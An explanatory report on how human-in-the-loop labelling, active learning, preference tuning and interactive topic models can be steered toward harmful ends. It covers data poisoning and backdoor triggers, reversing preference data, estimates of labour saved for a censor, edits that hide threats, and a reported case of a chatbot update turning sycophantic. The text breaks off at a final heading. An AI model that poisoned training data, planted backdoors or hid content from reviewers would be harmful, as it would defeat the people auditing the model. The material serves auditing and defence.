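# Malicious use of human-in-the-loop training: how labelling and feedback can steer a model toward harm, and how to guard against it

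## How people steer a model while it is being trained

In human-in-the-loop training, people repeatedly inspect, label, correct or rate examples, and the training software updates a machine-learning model from what they do. Spam filters, moderation tools and chatbots are often built this way. Developers use the method because a modest number of well-chosen human judgements can replace a very large labelled dataset. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as an accurate model at minimum cost.

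Because this kind of training relies on human judgement, people can also use it to push a model toward harm. Someone may run the whole process to produce a harmful model, or may slip bad labels or ratings into a process that someone else runs for a legitimate purpose. These cases need different defences, and telling them apart takes some familiarity with the training steps.

### One round of a labelling loop

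Five people who run a discussion forum with 200,000 archived posts might want a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to flag abusive posts. They can pay for about a thousand labels a week, and they begin by writing a guideline that states what counts as abuse. In the traditional moderation pipeline that *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes, people then label content according to the guideline, a model learns from their labels, and the platform keeps refining the model with feedback and new data. Some newer systems skip the labelling and put the guideline directly into the prompt of a language model (a model that produces text), which gives whoever writes the guideline most of the control over how the model is steered.

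Nobody on the team can read 200,000 posts, so they first group them by theme. A topic model does this by finding words that tend to occur together across documents, and an interactive topic model also lets a user adjust the result. *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* (2023) lists adding words to a topic, removing words, splitting topics and merging topics as possible adjustments, and *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (2019) also mentions removing documents. Adding the word "apple" to a topic can bring in vocabulary about fruit, and *User Ex Machina* (2021) warns that a correction that looks minor to the user could reconfigure the entire set of topics. The team uses the themes to decide where to look, so if someone merges a theme full of veiled threats into "sports banter", those posts may never reach a person who would recognise the threats.

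The next step is to choose which thousand posts to label. In active learning, software uses the current model to search the posts without labels (the unlabelled pool) and pick those the model most needs a person to label. The rule that scores and picks them is called the acquisition function. A common rule favours posts the model is least sure about, such as those it gives a 50 per cent chance of being abusive. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2021) report in *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* that active learning needs fewer labelled examples than random picking to achieve the same improvement.

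Real systems tend to combine several rules for selecting examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes how OpenAI does this for its moderation classifier. The developers take a large random sample of production data, score it with the latest model, and run three selections in parallel. One is random, one takes posts that score above a threshold for some category of undesired content, and one takes posts that score close to 0.5. They then pool the results and re-weight them. The random selection keeps part of the training data representative of what users send. It differs from a random audit sample, which is checked separately so that nobody in the loop can choose the examples.

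The thousand posts go to annotators, people (usually paid) who label or compare examples for whoever runs the training. Some projects also ask annotators to write the examples. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes a hate-speech detector built over four rounds. In each round, annotators wrote content meant to fool the current model, and the researchers then retrained it. In the last two rounds, the annotators drew on real hate sites to make their content more realistic. Annotators who supply the text as well as the label have much more room to shape the model than those who only label.

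Annotators disagree, so somebody has to merge their labels. Suppose the forum sends every post to three people and uses the majority label. A single hostile annotator can then change the outcome only where the other two split. Many projects cannot afford this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, reports that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each because of cost, although labellers agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. When only one person labels an example, that person's choice goes straight into training.

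The team retrains the classifier and deploys it. Forum members report abuse it missed and appeal against posts it wrongly flagged, and the team uses this feedback in the next round of training. A system can update on feedback immediately, or the feedback can be collected for retraining later. Wang and colleagues prefer later retraining for dialogue systems, because user feedback can be misleading and updating directly on it is risky.

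In human-in-the-loop training, each round depends on the one before. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, describes how the system's questions affect the person's answers, which become training data and shape what the system does afterwards. An early error can therefore make its own correction less likely. If the first week's labels teach the classifier that some insult is harmless, it will score posts containing that insult near zero. Rules that select uncertain or high-scoring posts for human review will then seldom select these, though random selection still might.

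### Preference tuning

Chatbots need a different kind of label, because an answer to an open question has no short list of correct categories. People instead compare two answers and choose the better one, or approve or disapprove of a single answer. Records of these choices are preference data. Developers often use them to train a reward model, which scores answers as people would, and then adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Preference tuning covers this adjustment and also the methods that learn from the choices directly, without a separate reward model. (The mathematics belongs with the vetting of preference judgements.)

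Human feedback can have a strong effect on a model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers tuned a model of 1.3 billion parameters on people's choices between summaries. Judges preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size trained only on example summaries. When the researchers optimised too hard against the reward model, it eventually gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

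An instruction to labellers can surface in a model's behaviour, as may have happened with InstructGPT. The researchers told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that admit uncertainty. The finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had one fairly clear answer. The researchers suspect this was partly because the instruction led labellers to favour hedging and the reward model learned that preference, but they did not test this explanation. Nobody wrote a rule telling the model to hedge, and someone who inspected only the model would have had trouble finding out where the habit came from.

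### The operator, the annotator and the outsider

Three kinds of people can steer a model during human-in-the-loop training. The InstructGPT paper describes all three fairly frankly when it discusses whom its model was aligned to.

The operator runs the training process, decides its purpose, and picks the annotators, the acquisition function and when to stop. For InstructGPT, the operators were the researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. An individual who decides what a model is tuned for is also an operator. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) considers users who adapt a language model to themselves, including a malicious user who tunes it to produce misogynistic comments in bulk.

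Annotators have less influence over a model than an operator does, but more than their job title suggests. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set the values of their language models, finds that annotators have substantial discretion once they have passed screening. It also finds that a few early projects published considerable detail on how they hired and trained annotators, while recent ones published none. So for the newer models the survey covers, an outside auditor cannot tell from the published record who the annotators were or how anyone checked them.

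An outsider has no role in the project but gives it data or ratings. OpenAI's customers were outsiders, since the prompts they sent determined what InstructGPT trained on. Forum members who write posts or report other people's are outsiders too, as are suppliers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers may tamper with third-party software libraries and that suppliers may add malicious code to a model.

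Individual outsiders have little control over a model's training, but feedback from very many of them can change the model considerably. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that probably combined, including an extra reward signal based on those ratings. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release. No one is reported to have caused the change deliberately, so a shift like this is not by itself evidence of malice.

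### Harmful purpose and corrupted input

The forum's classifier could do harm because its operator intended it to, even if the training is carried out honestly. The operator could change the guideline from "flag abusive posts" to "flag posts that criticise the government" without changing any later step. The annotators would still label carefully and agree with one another, the acquisition function would still save money, and the classifier would still score well on the operator's own tests.

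*Learning to summarize from human feedback* warns that its own technique, training on human feedback, makes it easier for malicious actors to train harmful models. Its examples are a model tuned to manipulate people's beliefs, make them dependent on the technology, or produce hurtful content aimed at particular individuals. Wu and colleagues repeat the warning in much the same words, so the two papers make one argument, and neither tested it experimentally. The argument is still plausible, because preference tuning works for any task where people can compare outputs, and nothing in the procedure requires their preferences to be decent.

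*Personalisation within bounds* cites GPT-4chan, a model that produced extremely toxic language, as an actual case of malicious use. GPT-4chan's maker trained it on posts scraped from the message board 4chan, without annotators rating its answers. The case therefore shows that people will build toxic models on purpose, but not how much human feedback would have helped them do so.

The other explanation is that the forum team meant well and somebody corrupted the training data. An annotator may have marked threats as harmless, or a group of users may have filed false reports. This is data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. NIST defines it as an adversary controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It classes the attack as an integrity violation when it makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives"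 and serve the adversary's instead.

Data poisoning is defined by interference with the operator's objectives, whether or not those objectives are good. An operator who trains a censorship classifier and gets one has not poisoned its data, however harmful the classifier, because the model does what the operator intended. Annotators who deliberately mislabel posts to sabotage that classifier are poisoning its data in the full technical sense.

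Three terms recur in experiments on poisoning. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that an attacker controls, so someone who controls 50 of the forum's thousand weekly labels has a rate of 5 per cent for that week. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A backdoored forum classifier might work normally on ordinary posts but approve any post that contains a particular phrase, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

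An outsider who can post on the forum but cannot label has to do the damage through the text alone, so the labels may all be correct. NIST calls attacks without control over the labels clean-label poisoning. Rechecking the labels against the guideline will catch the hostile annotator but may well miss this outsider.

Rechecking labels does not help when the purpose of the training is harmful, because the labels correctly follow a harmful guideline. The people best placed to notice are those who know what the model is for, and annotators often don't. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, did not know the context in which people would see the answers they judged. A data-labelling firm or a cloud provider may not know the model's purpose either unless it asks.

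The table sets out where each kind of person can act in the forum's loop, with preference tuning added for chatbots.

| Step | Who can steer it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the guideline | Operator | The purpose itself; what counts as abuse, or as a good answer |
| Grouping documents | Operator, or any user with editing rights; outsiders through the posts they write | Which themes exist, which words and documents belong to them, and so where the team looks |
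| Picking examples | Operator through the acquisition function; outsiders by adding posts to the unlabelled pool | Which posts reach a person, and which never do |
| Labelling | Annotators; operator through instructions and hiring | The label; also the text, where annotators write examples |
| Merging labels | Operator; annotators where few people label each post | Whose judgement counts when people disagree |
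| Retraining | Operator; suppliers of code or of a starting model | The weight of each kind of data, the timing of updates, the software |
| Preference tuning | Annotators and users who compare or rate answers; operator through the mix of reward signals | Which answers the model becomes more likely to give |
| Collecting reactions | Outsiders; operator by deciding which reactions to use | Reports, appeals and ratings that feed the next round |

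## Estimating what interactive labelling saves a malicious operator

A malicious operator can label documents without active learning or topic models, so these methods add to the danger only by saving work compared with the operator's other options. Withholding them will stop almost nobody if they save a few hours, but if they save months of paid labour, they may determine whether a small group can build the model.

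### How rare examples drive the cost

Suppose the forum's operator wants a classifier that flags criticism of the government, and one post in a hundred contains any. A labeller reading posts at random would have to label about 50,000 to collect 500 examples. If a topic model and active learning steer the labeller toward likely posts, and 20 per cent of those are relevant, the same 500 examples take about 2,500 labels. At 20 seconds a label, this cuts the work from 278 hours to 14, or from about seven working weeks to two days.

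The saving comes from the ratio of two shares. Call the share of relevant posts in the whole pool *p*, and the share among the posts that the search brings up *h*. Random reading takes 1/*p* labels for each relevant example and guided search takes 1/*h*, so guided search cuts the labelling by a factor of *h*/*p*. In the example that is 0.20/0.01, or 20. The factor falls quickly as the target becomes more common:

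| Share of relevant posts in the pool | Random labels for 500 relevant posts | Labels if guided search finds 20% relevant | Hours saved at 20 seconds a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 2,500 | 264 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 42 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 14 |
| 20% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |

Both the 20 per cent and the 20 seconds are assumptions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *ALTO*, estimate that a person labels about 100 documents an hour, or one every 36 seconds. At that pace the random route would take 500 hours and the guided route 25. They paid each participant $15 for a session with up to forty minutes of labelling. At that rate the random route would cost about $11,250 and the guided route about $560.

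Guided search also tends to give people documents that are harder to judge, because its selection rule favours uncertain cases. If each guided post took a minute and each random post still took 20 seconds, guided search would take 42 hours. It would still be much faster than random selection, but by a factor of less than seven.

The search also needs a few relevant posts to start from. If one post in a hundred is relevant, finding the first ten by random sampling takes about a thousand labels, or five and a half hours. Keywords can shorten this when the target has obvious vocabulary, such as a minister's name, but they help much less with sarcasm.

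### What active learning has saved in tests

The worked example counts relevant posts, but the operator wants a classifier that works. Experiments that measure accuracy show smaller savings.

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) ran the closest test to the forum's case, a simulation in *Is More Data Better?*. They took two collections that people had already labelled, one of Wikipedia editors' comments and one of tweets, and hid each label until the software selected that example. From each collection they built pools of 20,000 examples in which 50, 10 or 5 per cent were abusive. Each run began with 20 examples picked by keyword and added batches of 50, up to 2,000 labels. They tested two classifiers, a small language model pretrained on a large body of general text and a simpler model without pretraining.

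They asked how many labels each classifier needed to reach 90 per cent of the best F1 score achieved with all 20,000. F1 balances missed abuse against false alarms. On every pool, at least one version of active learning reached that level with 170 labels. At ALTO's pace, 170 labels take under two hours and 20,000 take 200, an apparent saving of about 198 hours.

Most of this saving comes from pretraining and from settling for 90 per cent of the full score, not from active learning. On the Wikipedia pools with 5 and 10 per cent abuse, the pretrained model needed only 100 to 150 more labels with randomly chosen examples than with active learning. That is two or three batches, or an hour to an hour and a half of work. An operator who downloaded a pretrained model and skipped active learning would have kept nearly all of the saving.

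This also changes the worked example. On the pool with 5 per cent abuse, random labelling reached the target after roughly 320 to 370 labels, which would contain fewer than 20 abusive comments. Even if all 20 keyword-picked examples were also abusive, the model had learned from fewer than 40 abusive comments. If 40 relevant posts were enough for the operator looking for criticism of the government, the operator would need to label 4,000 randomly chosen posts, which would take 22 hours. Guided search would take about one hour, so the saving would drop from 264 hours to 21. This is an extrapolation, because Kirk and colleagues did not test a pool with 1 per cent abuse, and subtle criticism may well take more examples than open insults. They warn that their collections contain mostly explicit abuse, which may have made the task easier.

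However, they also found that active learning helped more when abuse was rarer, because the rule that favours uncertain examples kept selecting abusive ones until the labelled set was nearly balanced. On the Wikipedia pool with 5 per cent abuse, the pretrained model scored 0.855 when trained on at most 2,000 chosen examples, against 0.807 when trained on all 20,000. So an operator hunting something rare may get a better classifier from active learning as well as a cheaper one. The 20 per cent hit rate in the worked example also looks more plausible, although raising the share from 1 per cent to 20 is proportionally a bigger increase than raising it from 5 to 50.

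*LabelBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a larger saving with images. It combined active learning with pretrained models and semi-supervised learning, which also trains the model on unlabelled examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, 2,750 chosen labels gave the same accuracy as 10,000 random ones (97.75 per cent). Earlier benchmarks had found less than a two-fold reduction on such tasks. Both results used pretraining and semi-supervised learning, so the difference comes from choosing the examples.

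The two studies seem to disagree about whether active learning still helps much with a pretrained model, most likely because they set different targets. Kirk and colleagues counted labels only until the model reached 90 per cent of the full score, which a pretrained model does early with almost any examples. Zhang and colleagues aimed for accuracy close to 98 per cent, where the remaining mistakes are in a few hard cases that random sampling seldom finds. If that is right, active learning adds most for an operator who needs few errors. A censor may not need such accuracy, since someone who wants a subject to disappear can tolerate deleting some innocent posts.

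A profiler instead wants to label everyone on an existing list. Zhang and colleagues measured this too, and they mention "categorizing existing userbases" as an ordinary use. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used 400,000 labels and had the model label the rest. The best selection rule left 90.1 per cent of the whole pool correctly labelled, against 83.4 per cent for random selection. On new photographs the gap was only about one point (77.4 against 76.1). So active learning helps more with sorting a fixed population than with judging newcomers.

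### What topic overviews have saved people

Simulations leave out the human labeller, who gets tired, misreads things and has to decide what the categories are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested ALTO, a labelling tool that combines a topic overview with active learning, on 40 freelancers. Each had forty minutes to invent labels and apply them to bills from a collection of 5,558 from the US Congress, while a classifier extended the labels to other bills.

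The researchers split the freelancers into four groups of ten. Two groups saw the bills sorted into 19 topics, and two saw a plain list. In each pair, the tool suggested the next bill to label by active learning for one group and at random for the other. The researchers then compared how the freelancers' labels grouped the bills with the categories that political scientists had assigned to them.

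The topic overview and active learning both improved the final result, but the overview improved it far more. For purity, the share of documents in a group that belong to its most common official category, the test statistic was 81 for the overview and 7 for active learning. People given the topic overview and random suggestions did better than people given a plain list and active learning.

The order was different after ten minutes, when the group with active learning and a plain list was ahead on average, though its lead was statistically clear on only one of the three measures. People with the topic overview needed time to look around before it helped them.

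These results measure quality after a fixed time, so they don't show how many hours were saved. The researchers fixed the time because active learning picks harder documents, which take longer to label, so comparing equal numbers of labels would have overstated its benefit. The groups were also small, and bills with formal titles are much tidier than forum posts.

A later study suggests the benefit is less general. In *Design and Empirical Evaluation of Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh (2018) asked people to answer three science policy questions by searching a collection of research grants, again with either a topic overview or a plain list. The two groups' final answers did not differ significantly, possibly because the questions already specified what to look for, whereas the freelancers reading bills had to work out the categories themselves.

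That difference matters for estimating misuse. An operator who wants posts about one banned protest already has the category, and so is more like the people searching grants. The topic overview probably gives more help to an operator who, more like the freelancers, wants to know what a population is complaining about before deciding what to suppress.

### Warnings from people who build the tools

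In *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models*, Li, Abaskohi and colleagues (2026) warn that better topic models could serve large-scale monitoring, profiling or manipulation of individuals or communities. They add that these risks are not unique to their method, but that stronger topic models may make such uses easier. Their topic model is not interactive, but their warning is about sorting people's writing by theme, which an interactive version would also do.

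In *Fast Few shot Self-attentive Semi-supervised Political Inclination Prediction*, Chakraborty, Goyal and Mukherjee (2022) built a classifier for social scientists and people who study media bias that infers which political party a Twitter user supports. In their ethics discussion, they warn that malicious entities could abuse such a tool, and that knowing the leanings of many people could expose those people to harm after a sudden change of regime. They want any service built on it to report only aggregate figures.

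Their results partly support the warning. They ran the classifier on 2,893 users' tweets from before 2017 and again on the same users' tweets from after 2018, and the two predictions matched for 91 per cent of users. A new regime could therefore learn a good deal from old posts, including those of people who had since stopped posting.

Zhang and colleagues list bias, overfitting and loss of privacy among the risks of label-saving methods, but they do not mention malicious operators. The benefits they list, including lower barriers for smaller organisations and faster adaptation of models to new tasks, would also go to a malicious small organisation.

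All of these are the researchers' opinions about what might happen, and none of the researchers tested the misuse they describe. Searches have found no experiment that measured a malicious operator using interactive topic modelling or active learning. The claim that either method helps such an operator is an inference from simulations and studies of honest users. The inference is reasonable, since neither method depends on what the labels are for, but how much either would help is unknown.

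### Harmful models that needed no new labels

The case against worrying much about interactive labelling is that a malicious operator has easier options. Chakraborty and colleagues built the sort of classifier the warnings describe without any hand labelling. They collected accounts that followed or retweeted each party's official account, removed those that followed both, and treated the rest as supporters. A classifier trained on these labels identified the leaning of US users with 93.7 per cent accuracy. In India, where they distinguished three parties, accuracy was 81.9 per cent.

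They also measured how much a little hand labelling adds to accuracy. With 50 labelled users, accuracy ranged from 95.2 to 97.3 per cent across four groups of US accounts. Fifty labels take half an hour at ALTO's pace, so a method that halved the number of labels would save only fifteen minutes.

The shortcut works because many people show their politics by whom they follow, but Chakraborty and colleagues leave people who have a leaning and no political links online as an open problem. Careful dissidents are likely to be in that group. The operator has no free labels for them and would have to find examples some other way.

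An operator can instead put a harmful guideline into a language model's prompt, as some moderation systems already do with their own written guidelines. In the worked example, the model would read all 200,000 posts, so nobody would have to find the relevant 1 per cent by hand. The operator may still want people to check some of the model's decisions, but a fair check needs a random sample, and active learning doesn't help draw one.

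The same shift is under way in topic modelling. Li and colleagues had a small language model suggest a one-word theme for each document, then trained a topic model on the probabilities the language model gave to different words, without anyone adjusting the topics. On a collection of short programming questions, the purity of one standard topic model rose from 0.27 to as much as 0.80. They also tested search by retrieving the five documents with topics most similar to a given document's. With the best version of their method, 87 per cent of the retrieved documents shared the original document's category, compared with 31 per cent for the best existing method.

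That figure is a measured counterpart of *h* in the worked example, obtained without a labelling loop. It would be lower for a category as rare as one in a hundred, which this benchmark was not designed to test. Still, the language models had only 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, so an operator could run one without a large budget or a commercial provider's permission.

Other makers of harmful models have reused existing work. GPT-4chan was trained on 4chan posts that academic researchers had already collected and released. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company reported inverting the toxicity objective of a model for designing medicines, so that it generated toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

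An operator can reverse preference tuning in a similar way. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in each record trains the model toward what people rejected. If the original raters chose safe answers over dangerous ones, the reversed data teaches the model to give the dangerous ones. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts some that their makers deliberately made harmful this way.

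An operator who reverses existing labels hires no annotators and writes no guideline. The original raters worked carefully for a good purpose, but the better their labels are, the more useful they are to this operator. Limiting access to labelling tools would not prevent this misuse, though developers can try to make a released model harder to retune.

### How much risk the method adds

Interactive labelling seems to add little risk for most harmful classifiers. An operator who wants to detect open support for a party or open abuse of a minister can use free labels, a pretrained model or a prompt. Compared with these options, active learning might save a few hours. The 264 hours in the worked example is close to a worst case, because the example assumes that the operator needs 500 relevant posts, has no language model and starts by reading posts at random.

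The larger figure could apply in some cases, such as coded speech, where a community adopts a joke or a misspelling to get round a filter. A language model trained before the code appeared may not recognise it, and followers' lists won't reveal it. People who know the community can recognise it, and active learning would send them the posts the model is unsure about. The code will also change once the filter starts catching it, so the operator has to label again. If each change needs 40 new examples and one post in a hundred is an example, guided search saves about 21 hours each time, or roughly a thousand hours a year if the code changes weekly.

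The number of people involved may matter more than the money. A state censor can afford $11,250, and so can many companies. But at ALTO's pace, 50,000 labels take 500 hours of reading, so the operator has to hire several people and tell them what to look for. One of them may object, leak the guideline or ask what it is for. An operator who needs only 25 hours can do the reading alone. Nobody has measured how often annotators stop a harmful project, so this obstacle is speculative, but it applies to small secretive groups and large institutions alike.

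An auditor or someone at a labelling firm can make a rough version of this estimate for a particular project from four figures: how common the target is in the pool, how many relevant examples the classifier needs, how long a label takes, and how well a language model does with the guideline alone. They can measure the last by giving the model the guideline and running it on a few hundred posts that people have labelled, including enough relevant ones to count how many it misses.

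Suppose a customer wants to sort users by their support for two well-known parties. The users are easy to find and free labels exist, so refusing to supply an active learning tool would delay the customer by perhaps half an hour. That delay is too short to be a reason for refusing the work, though the firm may have other, excellent reasons. A second customer wants to track a banned religious group's changing slang, which appears in one post in a thousand. Finding forty examples would take 40,000 random labels, or 222 hours, and a language model misses most of the slang. If 20 per cent of the posts found by guided search were relevant, the work would take about an hour, so the tool is a large part of what this customer is asking for.

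## Checking whether a topic model has been steered by its user

The freelancers who tested ALTO gained more from the topic overview than from active learning, so anyone who can edit an overview has a good deal of influence over later labels. On the forum, that could be a moderator who doesn't want the team to find certain posts. The moderator's edits would look much like an honest user's corrections. To tell them apart, an auditor has to know what an edit does inside the model and what the model would look like without it.

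### What one edit changes

Most interactive topic models build on latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) or a similar model. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A forum post might be 70 per cent sports and 30 per cent complaints about moderators. If the word "goal" has probability 0.02 in the sports topic and 0.001 in the complaints topic, the chance that any one word of the post is "goal" is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0143.

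The software works these numbers out from the documents. A common method, Gibbs sampling, gives every word in every document a provisional topic, then goes through the whole collection many times and picks a new topic for each word in turn. The probability of picking a topic is proportional to the product of two quantities. One is how much of the document already belongs to that topic. The other is how common the word is in the topic:

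(times the word occurs in the topic + its prior) ÷ (all words in the topic + the priors of the whole vocabulary)

A prior is a small imaginary count that every word starts with. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words with a prior of 0.01 each, so the priors add up to 100. The sports topic contains 1,000 words of text, and "visit" accounts for 5 of them, mostly in posts about away matches. Its probability is 5.01 ÷ 1,100, or 0.0046. When the moderator adds "visit" to the topic, the software raises its prior by 100. The probability becomes 105.01 ÷ 1,200, or 0.0875, which is about 19 times as high. Every other word in the topic loses about 8 per cent of its probability.

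The edit then changes the mix of topics in documents. Suppose a post saying someone should "expect a visit" is evenly divided between the sports topic and a topic of threats. If "visit" was equally likely in both topics before the edit, the software had an even chance of assigning it to either. After the edit, it assigns the word to sports 95 per cent of the time. That raises the sports share of the post, which makes the software more likely to assign the post's other words to sports too.

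An added weight of 100 is harder to see in a big topic than in a small one. In a topic of 100,000 words, it would raise the probability of "visit" only to about 0.001, too low for the short list of top words that most tools display. But that is still 21 times its previous probability, so the pull on individual posts is about as strong as in a small topic. An auditor therefore needs the weights themselves as well as the word lists.

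### Four ways feedback enters a model

The worked example uses an informed prior, which works as if the word had already been assigned to the topic many times. The user's choice holds until the evidence from the documents outweighs it. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* uses a prior of 100 for the starting words when a user creates or splits a topic. When a user adds a word to an existing topic, the paper sets the extra weight to the difference between that word's count and the top word's count.

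A constraint instead penalises assignments that break the user's rule. In the same paper, the software multiplies the probability of a forbidden assignment by 10⁻⁸. *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* multiplies it by zero, making the constraint hard. Constraints can only move words that are in the documents, whereas a prior adds imaginary ones.

Anchor words give a user more control over the topics. An anchor word has a non-negligible probability in only one topic, as "blizzard" might in a topic about winter weather. The software counts how often each pair of words appears together, describes each ordinary word as a weighted mixture of the anchors, and uses the weights to work out the topics. In *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (Dasgupta, Poulis and Tosh, 2019), users sort about 500 candidate anchors into groups, each of which becomes a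 topic, and drop the ones that do not interest them.

Because each anchor stands for a whole topic, a few choices can change the whole model. Dasgupta and colleagues simulated a well-informed user who picked ten words for each of 20 newsgroups. They then predicted each post's newsgroup from the ten posts with the most similar topics. The predictions were right 33 to 34 per cent of the time with grouped anchors, 22 per cent when the same words were used as constraints, and 14 per cent with no feedback. An auditor therefore cannot judge a user's influence by counting edits.

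A user can also steer the model by dropping anchors. In one version of the method, the software builds the model only from the anchors the user kept. It then has to describe words about a discarded subject as mixtures of the remaining anchors, so that subject disappears as a topic and its documents are filed under others. An older technique, which averages several chosen words into an artificial anchor, can go wrong even with an honest user. The artificial anchor may fall in the middle of the vocabulary instead of at its edge, and the software then assigns many other words fairly arbitrarily.

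*Labeled Interactive Topic Models* (Seelman, Zhang and Boyd-Graber, 2023) describes a method that lets users change a topic in a neural topic model by typing a label for it. These models represent words and topics as positions in a space where related words lie close together, and the method moves the topic toward the label's position. In the paper's example, which uses documents about an outbreak of dengue fever, a topic whose top words included "time", "however" and "haiti" got the label "india". Its top words became "india", "genotype", "denv", "asian", "study" and "singapore", although the user had typed only "india".

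Twenty people also searched about 1,500 news documents, and only some of them could add labels. A single label could bring many new documents into a topic. The people who could label chose documents that scored higher for relevance on four of the five questions. However, the score was based on matching words in the question, and people often typed those same words as labels, so the scoring method may account for some of the improvement.

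### Obedient models and good models

How well a topic model follows its user's edits is a separate question from how good its topics are. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* measured both on 7,000 news articles in 14 categories, using two kinds of simulated user. One kind knew the true categories and tried to make a muddled topic clearer, while the other made random edits. The paper tested each of seven kinds of edit 100 times, with three versions of the software.

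Control here is the change that happened divided by the change the user asked for. If a user wants a word to go from 20th place to 1st and it reaches 10th, control is 10 ÷ 19, or 0.53. When the sensible user added a word, the two versions based on priors scored 0.98 and the version based on constraints scored 0.86. When the random user created a topic from unrelated words, the prior-based versions scored 0.98 and 1.00. The constraint-based version scored 0.08 because the articles contained no such topic for it to find.

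In one example, a user wants to add "injustice" to a topic about law, where the word ranks 1,035th. A constraint raises it only to 631st, even if the software assigns every occurrence of the word to that topic. An informed prior raises it to first.

The constraint version generally produced better topics, as measured by coherence, which is higher when a topic's top words often appear together in other text (here, Wikipedia). The differences were statistically significant for six of the seven edits but tiny. On a scale from −1 to 1, merging two topics raised coherence by 0.0006 with constraints and hardly changed it with priors. Creating a topic lowered it by roughly 0.001 in every version. Because these changes are so small, coherence would be a poor way to detect steering.

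The paper ends by asking how a system should tell users that their wishes "do not comport with reality", and suggests that control may be undesirable in such cases. The question concerns mistaken users, but a malicious user already knows that the documents don't support the edit, and would choose the tool that follows edits more closely. An auditor might be able to find unsupported edits by applying each logged edit once as a prior and once as a constraint, then comparing the results. A word that ranks first under one method and 631st under the other has little support in the documents. Nobody has tested this as a check on steering.

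### Damage the user does not see

*User Ex Machina* tested how much one user action can change a topic model. The researchers fitted a baseline model to 9,160 Reuters news stories that people had already sorted by subject. They then ran 167 variations, each with one simulated user action, and scored each variation by how far it moved from the baseline, on average, across eight measures of quality.

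Removing words that occur in fewer than 10 per cent of documents had the largest effect, with a score of 0.19. Removing words that occur in more than 75 per cent had almost no effect. Merging topics, splitting them or changing their number generally had less effect than choices made before training. In nearly all cases, the action made the model worse.

The finding about rare words matters for the forum because a user may be able to steer the model without editing any topic. The name of a small banned group, or its members' phrase for a threat, will occur in far fewer than 10 per cent of posts. A filter on rare words would delete it before the topic model runs, and the setting would look like routine data cleaning.

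The researchers also drew the kind of dashboard analysts commonly see, showing the five largest topics and their top words. Some actions changed the small topics but left this dashboard almost intact, so a user could easily miss the changes. Topic numbers and the selection of top words also sometimes changed a lot when the model itself had barely changed. An auditor who compares two screenshots could therefore miss real damage or see damage where there is none.

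The researchers simulated mostly random actions, one at a time. A person trying to hide a subject would choose edits deliberately and could combine several, so the results are weak evidence of how much harm such a person could do. The researchers also didn't ask people whether they noticed the changes, so the conclusion that users miss the damage is inferred from what the dashboard displays.

### How a skewed overview reaches the labels

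*Improving the TENOR of Labeling* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor to ALTO whose rules show how topics can determine what people label. The software scores each document by multiplying the classifier's uncertainty about it by the share of the document that belongs to its main topic. It then picks the topic with the highest median score and, within that topic, the document with the highest score.

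Suppose the forum has a theme of 1,000 veiled threats with scores around 0.6 and a theme of 9,000 posts of sports banter with scores around 0.1. While the themes are separate, the software sends people to the threats first. If the moderator merges them, nine in ten posts in the merged theme are banter, so its median score falls to about 0.1. The software then sends people to any theme with a higher median first, although the classifier's uncertainty about the threats has not changed.

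Their software also gives the classifier each document's topic shares alongside its words. After the merge, those shares would make threats and banter look alike. The classifier could still learn the difference from the words, but only if people labelled enough threats, which the merge has made less likely.

An overview can also influence people directly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), language models suggested topic names to users who were sorting summaries of bills from the US Congress, and the users approved 93 per cent of the suggestions. When later asked questions about the collection, between 5 and 13 per cent of the people in each group that used a language-model tool repeated topic descriptions word for word. The suggestions were not deliberately skewed, so the study does not show that people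 would accept skewed ones as readily. Users approved only 62 per cent of the suggestions for a collection of invented science-fiction plots, so people may check more carefully when suggestions fit less well.

### Overviews written by language models

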